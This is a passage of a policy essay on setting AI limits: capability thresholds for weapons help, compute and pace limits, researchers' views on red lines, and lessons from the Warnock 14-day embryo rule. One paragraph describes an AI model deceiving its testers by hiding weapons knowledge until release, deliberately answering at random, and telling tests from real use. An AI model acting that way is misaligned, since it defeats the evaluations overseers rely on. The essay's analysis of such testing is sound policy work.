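| Choose the harm | A biological attack that kills more than 50 people | How much harm is too much |
| Describe how it could happen | A science graduate tries to produce a known virus | Which attackers and methods to consider |
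| Identify the ability that matters | Finding mistakes in laboratory work | What stops most attackers now |
| Design a test | Volunteers plan the work with or without the AI | Whether success in the test means success in reality |
| Set a score | The AI raises the success rate by 25 percentage points | How much margin to leave |
| Choose the action | The company may not release the model | Whether any benefit could justify going ahead |

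The figure of 50 deaths comes from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a proposal from the AI company Anthropic under which the US government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on about that scale and a judge agreed. In California the number helps decide which risks a company must assess and report, whereas in Anthropic's proposal it would limit the government's power to stop a model. A number that suits one purpose may be far too high or too low for the other.

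The hardest step is estimating harm from a test result. Jackson and colleagues describe abilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. A model might give excellent instructions for making a weapon but add little danger because attackers can't get the materials. Another model with the same score might be much more dangerous because its users can connect it to laboratory equipment. A good test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it to kill people. Tests also become less informative as models approach full marks.

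### How high to set the score

Raman and colleagues suggest some exact scores. They recommend stopping at a "substantial" increase in danger, before it becomes "severe", because estimates are uncertain and users often find ways around a model's safeguards. A small increase that researchers can only just detect should lead to more testing instead, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to look for one.

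For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the proposed limit depends on how testers measure the model's effect. If they estimate an attacker's chance of success, or rate the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, the limit is an increase of 25 percentage points. If they compare non-experts with experts, the limit is half the gap between them, as long as that is at least 10 points. The 25-point limit matches a warning level Anthropic was using at the time, and the half-gap limit leaves a margin before novices perform like experts. Both are sensible starting points, but the argument does not rule out other figures, such as 20 or 30 points.

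An increase in percentage points can also be a poor guide to danger. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and 1 per cent succeed. A model that raised their success rate to 20 per cent would lead to 19 more successful attacks a year, yet the increase of 19 points would be below the limit. If a single expert tried once a year, a model that raised the expert's success rate from 60 to 85 per cent would reach the limit but lead to only one more successful attack every four years on average. A threshold based on risk would treat these cases very differently because it would also depend on the number of attempts.

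The increase is hard to measure precisely. Suppose 50 volunteers work without the AI and 50 with it, and 20 per cent of the first group succeed compared with 40 per cent of the second. The estimated increase is 20 points, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38, so the true effect could easily be above 25. Testers would need roughly 615 people in each group to narrow the margin of error to 5 points either way. Raman and colleagues say that a company could compare either the average or the top of the range with the limit. In this example, the model would pass on the average but fail on the top of the range.

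The effect of a limit also depends on what each new model is compared with. If a company compares each model with its last one, it could release five models that each add 10 points and never reach the limit, although the fifth would be 50 points more helpful than an internet search. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and the Vermeer experts made the same mistake. A fixed comparison, such as what people can do with the internet alone, avoids it.

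Their threshold for deception measures the danger only indirectly. They fear that a model might deceive the people testing it, for instance by hiding its knowledge of weapons until after its release. Since nobody can reliably detect this, they propose measuring whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use, which it would need to do to deceive testers in this way. A model that guesses would be right half the time, so they set the limit at 60 per cent. The limit would not apply if there were strong evidence that the model shares its developers' aims.

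They call this number preliminary, and admit that a deceptive model could answer at random to hide what it knows. The number was also out of date within three months. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that one of Google's models, given one transcript of a test and one of real use, rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, well above chance. Companies have kept releasing models since then. That may have been reckless, or the ability may be too common among useful models to be a good reason for stopping.

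### What AI researchers think of red lines

Campaigners often call such limits red lines. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

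The interviews were about AI that does AI research. Some people fear that such systems could build better successors, which would build still better ones, until humans lost control. Of the 25 researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the researchers were divided over red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should prompt a major response from developers or governments.

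Even supporters saw difficulties with such limits. One, according to a forecasting researcher, was that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A rule that AI must never start a runaway process of self-improvement describes the danger exactly, but nobody could tell in advance whether a system would break it. It would be easy to check whether a system scored above a limit of 80 per cent on a set of research tasks, but a harmless system might score 85 and a dangerous one 75.

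Field and colleagues call this the specification problem. It is a real difficulty, but probably not an unavoidable one. A regulator could measure how fast a company's research goes with and without AI, which is fairly concrete and still closely related to the danger. This would require more intrusive inspection, because the company would have to open its laboratories to the regulator.

Several researchers doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a limit might come too early and block useful work, or too late to achieve anything. One company researcher thought AI might automate research without much happening, which would make an earlier ban look silly. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy",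 which resembles Warnock's reason for counting days.

Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Five clearly preferred this to rigid limits. But a person can want both, and enforcing a limit would require the same information. The need for it would be greater if companies increasingly kept their best research systems for internal use, as 17 of the 25 researchers expected. The study is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 interviews and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

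### Limits on the pace of progress

A government could also limit how fast AI improves, without forbidding any particular level of capability. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging slower growth in AI capabilities. WLRN reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, did too. President Trump dismissed the idea two days later and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

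The reason for a pace limit differs from the reason for a ban. In 17 of the 25 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. If that is the problem, slower progress would help, and no ability would have to be banned permanently. Someone who thinks nobody could ever control a superintelligence has less reason to be satisfied with a pace limit, which only delays its arrival. The extra time might still be useful if researchers used it to learn how to control one.

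*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress as the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing their models. The office could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Two Democrats and one Republican published the draft in early December. Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models, but neither deals with pace.

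The quoted clause contains no number, so somebody would have to choose a scale and a rate. One possible scale is the length of task that AI can complete. The research group METR measures this by how long the task takes a skilled person, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. One researcher in the interviews took this length to be doubling every four months. Suppose the best model can do a 10-hour task, and the law allows the length to double only once a year. After two years the best model could do a 40-hour task, compared with a 640-hour task if the length had kept doubling every four months. Reaching 640 hours would take six years instead of two.

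At the same rate, task length would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months before most of the bill's measures took effect. But the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

A rate of growth also depends on the scale. Going from one hour to two and going from 100 hours to 200 are both doublings, but there is no reason to think they are equally dangerous. The law would have to specify whose progress it limits. If each company could at most double its own performance each year, a company that started behind could never catch a leader that used the full allowance. If the limit applied to the best model anywhere, companies would need to know what their competitors were about to release.

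Companies can measure a model's abilities only after training it, so they might spend a fortune on a model and then find that it had improved too much. Limiting the growth of training compute would avoid this, but would control only part of the progress. If compute doubled each year and better methods tripled what it could achieve, the combined effect would equal a sixfold increase in compute. A freeze on compute would still leave the threefold improvement, and AI that does research might speed that up. Anyone who wants to control the pace of AI therefore has to limit research methods as well, as MIRI proposes, or limit abilities directly and accept that companies will sometimes learn only after training that they have exceeded the limit.

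### Compute bans compared with capability thresholds

Compute bans are easier to enforce than capability thresholds. A company can work out before it starts whether a training run is legal, and inspectors can look for the chips. With a capability threshold, a company may cross the line by accident, and inspectors need a test that both sides trust. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework because self-improvement, loss of control and even the ability to help with weapons "lack agreed evaluation methods". Under the framework, a government office would have developed those methods later, together with the companies that the office was meant to evaluate.

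However, a compute limit becomes harder to enforce as it is lowered. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would affect a few enormous data centres, while a ban at 10²⁴ would affect anyone with about $1 million. The highest limits are therefore the easiest to enforce, but they also leave the most room for dangerous systems.

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to known harms. A rule about help with biological weapons covers a small model that gives such help and leaves a large but harmless one alone, while a compute ban does the opposite. But Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. A compute ban gives some protection against abilities nobody expected, which is a strong argument for people who mainly fear a system unlike any that exists. People who worry mainly about weapons and hacking have more reason to prefer capability thresholds.

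As training methods improve, a compute ban must be lowered regularly to cover the same abilities, while a rule against helping novices make a virus keeps its meaning, although testers must keep replacing their tests. It is therefore risky to require a new law for every change to a compute limit. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would do so for its requirement that companies submit models above 10²⁶ FLOP for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

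If officials can easily change the limit, companies will press them to raise it. One solution would be to let officials lower the limit on their own, so that it can keep up with better training methods, but require the legislature to approve any increase.

Officials would still need a way to decide how far to lower the limit, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using capability tests. If models had once needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score on a broad set of tests, and a new one reached it with 4 × 10²⁴, an expert panel could lower the limit to match. Companies would know the current limit before they began training, and no single test would have to detect a dangerous model. But a company that had found a better method could keep the limit high by not publishing its results, so the panel would need access to models that companies use only internally.

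## How far the embryo limit is a model for AI

Several British politicians and writers have suggested that AI policy should learn from the Warnock committee, but they have drawn different lessons from it. The peers who made the comparison in Parliament this year did not ask for a numerical limit.

### Who makes the comparison

A House of Lords committee reported on the comparison as early as 2018, in *AI in the UK*. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, had told the committee that Warnock's work "settled public opinion" while the technology was still developing, which allowed Britain to benefit from it. Matt Hancock, a government minister, cited the HFEA as an example for a planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, where he wanted technical experts who knew what was possible to work with ethicists who understood what should be done. Unlike the HFEA, however, the centre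 was not going to regulate or carry out inspections.

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, devotes a chapter of *AI needs you* (2024) to the Warnock committee. She looks to the space race, IVF and the internet as precedents for AI, and rejects the common comparison with the atomic bomb. According to a review in the Morning Star, she points out that Warnock managed to produce agreed rules during the culture wars of the 1980s. *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* briefly sets out her general lesson, that scientists and politicians have worked with the public to guide powerful technologies before and can do so again. Her three hopeful cases show that this is possible, but they don't show how often it works.

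Baroness Harding (2026), in *AI Systems*, returned to the subject in a Lords debate on 8 January. She said that Warnock's committee had settled what ought to be done, including the 14-day rule, when embryos could survive in the laboratory for only a couple of days. They could in fact survive for about seven days, but that was still well short of the limit. The government's AI Security Institute tests what advanced models do, and she wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out what the models should do.

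The minister who replied did not take up the proposal. When peers raised it again on 26 January, they were told that the institute's approach "is bearing great fruit" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). Three days later Lord Hunt, with support from the campaign group ControlAI, used the Warnock example to argue for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Tarassenko supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence but thought nobody could enforce a moratorium (debate reprinted by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

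### The argument in outline

The fullest version of the argument goes further than most of these people did:

1. In the early 1980s, the British public was divided over a fast-moving science.
2. A committee of people from different backgrounds recommended a clear limit, and Parliament made it law.
3. The limit earned the public's trust and allowed research to continue.
4. AI now presents the same conditions.
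5. So a similar committee could produce a limit that does the same for AI.

Premise 3 overstates what the limit achieved. The committee did not settle public opinion in 1984, since the House of Commons voted for a ban within a year and Parliament adopted the limit only in 1990.

The limit was also only part of what the committee achieved. In an interview, Warnock called the 14-day rule and the recommendation to set up a regulator the committee's best and most essential work. In *The Embryo and the Regulator*, a speech he gave as the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson described Warnock's "essential bargain" as letting scientists and doctors do their work as long as it was tightly regulated. People remembered the number, but it might not have earned much trust without inspectors.

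### Laboratories and inspectors

Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. Embryo research takes place in a few laboratories under a single regulator, which the UK government's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) calls "a small and focused body". Under this system, Thompson said, every embryo counts and someone must account for it. That is feasible because embryos are scarce and nobody can copy one. Anyone who obtains an AI model's files can make as many copies as they like.

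Britain has no equivalent regulator for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with particular harms from AI but that no single body co-ordinates them. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth". The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, but only with the companies' consent. Lord Tarassenko asked the government to consult on giving the institute legal power to test models.

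Britain's lack of an AI regulator is a less important difference than it seems, because Parliament could create one. Britain had no embryo regulator either when Warnock's committee began work. The committee's recommendation led to one, and a committee on AI could make a similar recommendation.

A harder problem is that most of the leading AI companies are foreign. Parliament could control every embryo laboratory in Britain, and those were the ones that worried the British public. On 8 January the minister, Lord Leong, acknowledged that American companies are the main providers of the most capable models (record reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2026)). A British limit on training would therefore not reach most of the companies it was meant for. The government could stop them selling certain models in Britain, but they could still train those models elsewhere.

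### Rivals

Far more money and military power are at stake in AI than in embryo research, even though embryologists compete to publish first and fertility treatment is now a business. Lord Markham objected that a one-sided moratorium would restrain Britain while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. He expected whoever built superintelligence first to take everything.

Lord Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so Markham was partly attacking a proposal Hunt had not made. But he was right that breaking an AI limit could have much worse consequences for other countries than breaking the embryo limit. A laboratory abroad that keeps an embryo for 20 days does not make British embryos less protected or put people in Britain in danger, but a company abroad that builds a system nobody can control could harm people everywhere, however carefully British companies behave. A limit on superintelligence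 therefore works only if almost every capable country complies, whereas Britain could benefit from the 14-day rule even if no other country had adopted it.

Hunt also said Warnock's framework became a competitive advantage for Britain. This is plausible, because British scientists knew what they could do while those in some other countries faced bans or uncertainty. But the advantage came from allowing research as well as limiting it. The committee's majority rejected the view that embryo research should stop, so its example is a rather poor model for a moratorium on all advanced AI. It is a better model for a ban on superintelligence that lets companies keep building less capable systems under clear rules. The 14-day rule likewise prohibited something nobody could yet do and left existing research legal.

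### How soon a limit would bind

The law limited how long scientists could grow human embryos in the lab. Embryology seemed to be moving fast in 1984, but scientists took 32 years to get from about seven days to 13, so they had little reason to fight the limit, and the public had time to get used to it.

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown about fourfold a year, doubling every six months. If a government followed the committee's example and set a limit at twice the largest training run, companies would reach it in about six months. To stay out of reach for ten years at that rate, the limit would have to be about a million times the largest run. Such a high limit would not reassure people, because a company might build something dangerous long before reaching it.

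The committee's timetable would also be a problem. The committee took two years to report, and in that time the largest training runs would grow about 16-fold at the same rate. Britain took eight years from appointing the committee to passing the Act, during which training runs would grow about 65,000-fold. Growth may well slow down, but a committee on AI would still need to publish interim advice, or recommend a method for setting the number instead of the number itself.

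The 14-day limit has kept its meaning better than a compute limit can. A normal human embryo develops about as far in 14 days now as it did in 1984, but better training methods keep increasing what a model trained with a given number of FLOP can do.

Limits based on ability have a different problem, because people don't agree on what the terms mean. Viscount Camrose, who spoke for the Conservatives on 8 January, said that governments, companies and researchers use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a huge variety of things, and that regulation would lag behind until they agreed on a definition. Embryo law has some of the same trouble. Thompson called the Act's definition of an embryo vague and "now arguably inadequate". But in 1990 almost everyone knew which objects in a laboratory were embryos, and the difficult cases, such as cloned embryos and embryo models, came later.

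### Few companies and no treaty

Supporters of the comparison have a good reply to the point about inspection, which is that few companies have the money and equipment to train the largest models. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on LabourList, quotes the Labour Party's election promise of binding rules for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Lord Goldsmith told the Lords that these models depend on advanced chips, and that the specialised machines used to make the chips are scarce. He asked whether governments should control who gets the chips, and whether data centres should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do.

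Markham thought instead that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide. Goldsmith seems to be right about today's largest training runs, because a data centre that costs billions of dollars is hard to hide. Markham's view becomes more convincing as chips and methods improve and smaller groups can afford to match what the leaders did a few years before. The small number of companies is therefore a good reason to start licensing them soon, but a regulator may not always have so few to watch.

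The other reply is that the 14-day limit spread to more than a dozen countries without a treaty. In a Lords debate on fertility law in June, reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker said Warnock's committee had followers "the world over". AI thresholds can also spread without a treaty. California and New York both wrote a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP into law in 2025, probably copying it from an American executive order that President Trump had already revoked.

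Countries could easily copy the 14-day limit when none of their scientists could keep embryos alive that long, and gaps between countries' rules did little harm. Copying could also work for AI testing and reporting rules, which are useful even if only some countries have them. A ban on superintelligence needs wider agreement, and President Trump has rejected the idea. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

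### What AI policy could borrow

A mixed committee would also be useful for AI, but with a different job. The dispute about embryos was mainly about values, so more embryology would not have ended it. Much of the dispute about superintelligence is about facts. Lord Tarassenko named experts who disagree about how near it is, from Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it may be close, to Yann LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off. Philosophers and social workers can't settle that question, but they could help decide how much risk to accept for better medicines, or whether companies should have to prove that a system is safe before they build it.

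The members would also need someone to teach them the science, as Anne McLaren did for Warnock's committee. Many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that make them. Two of the four experts Tarassenko suggested consulting, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, were running AI companies at the time. A committee could still learn from them, but it would need independent advisers to check what they said.

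A licensing body may be the most useful part of the model, because Parliament could create one before anybody agreed on a number. The body could examine each large project, as the HFEA does, and learn from the early ones where to set a general limit. It would need more freedom to change its rules than the HFEA has. The HFEA proposed reforms in 2023, and according to PoliticsHome, the government had still not formally responded when the site published Nuffield's appeal for new legislation. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, says that much of the 1990 Act still works but other parts are increasingly out of date. The speaker in June who praised Warnock warned that being first can leave a country behind later, as happened with Britain's railways. An AI law that took as long to amend would become outdated much sooner.

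AI policymakers could also give their reasons in public, as the committee did. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics attributes the long life of the 1990 Act partly to the ethical foundations that the Warnock Report gave it. Stated reasons would also help experts judge whether an AI limit still worked. If a government explained that it had chosen a compute limit to prevent systems that could automate AI research, experts could tell when better methods had made the limit too high, rather than arguing only about whether it felt too strict.

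### Burnham's line on human control

The committee also had the advantage of setting its limit before anyone could reach it, and this may still be possible for AI that can improve itself without human direction. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was near a tipping point at which AI could do this. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

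10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good. The statement contains no number and does not mention Warnock.

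Human control is so far a principle rather than a limit. Warnock's committee started from a similar position, when nearly everyone agreed that there should be some barriers but not on where to put them. Governments can agree to human control while meaning different things by it. A company whose AI does nearly all its research could say that humans are in control because a manager approves the budget. To turn the principle into something like the 14-day rule, officials would have to say which decisions a person must make and how an inspector could tell whether a person had really made them. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those details may begin to settle these questions.

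In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government said that was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

A limit on AI self-improvement without human involvement would be easiest to agree on while no company has to give anything up to comply. Embryo researchers were in that position in 1984, but they were decades away from their limit, and AI companies may be much closer to this one. Burnham hopes to secure the compact during Britain's presidency of the G20, whose leaders meet in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.
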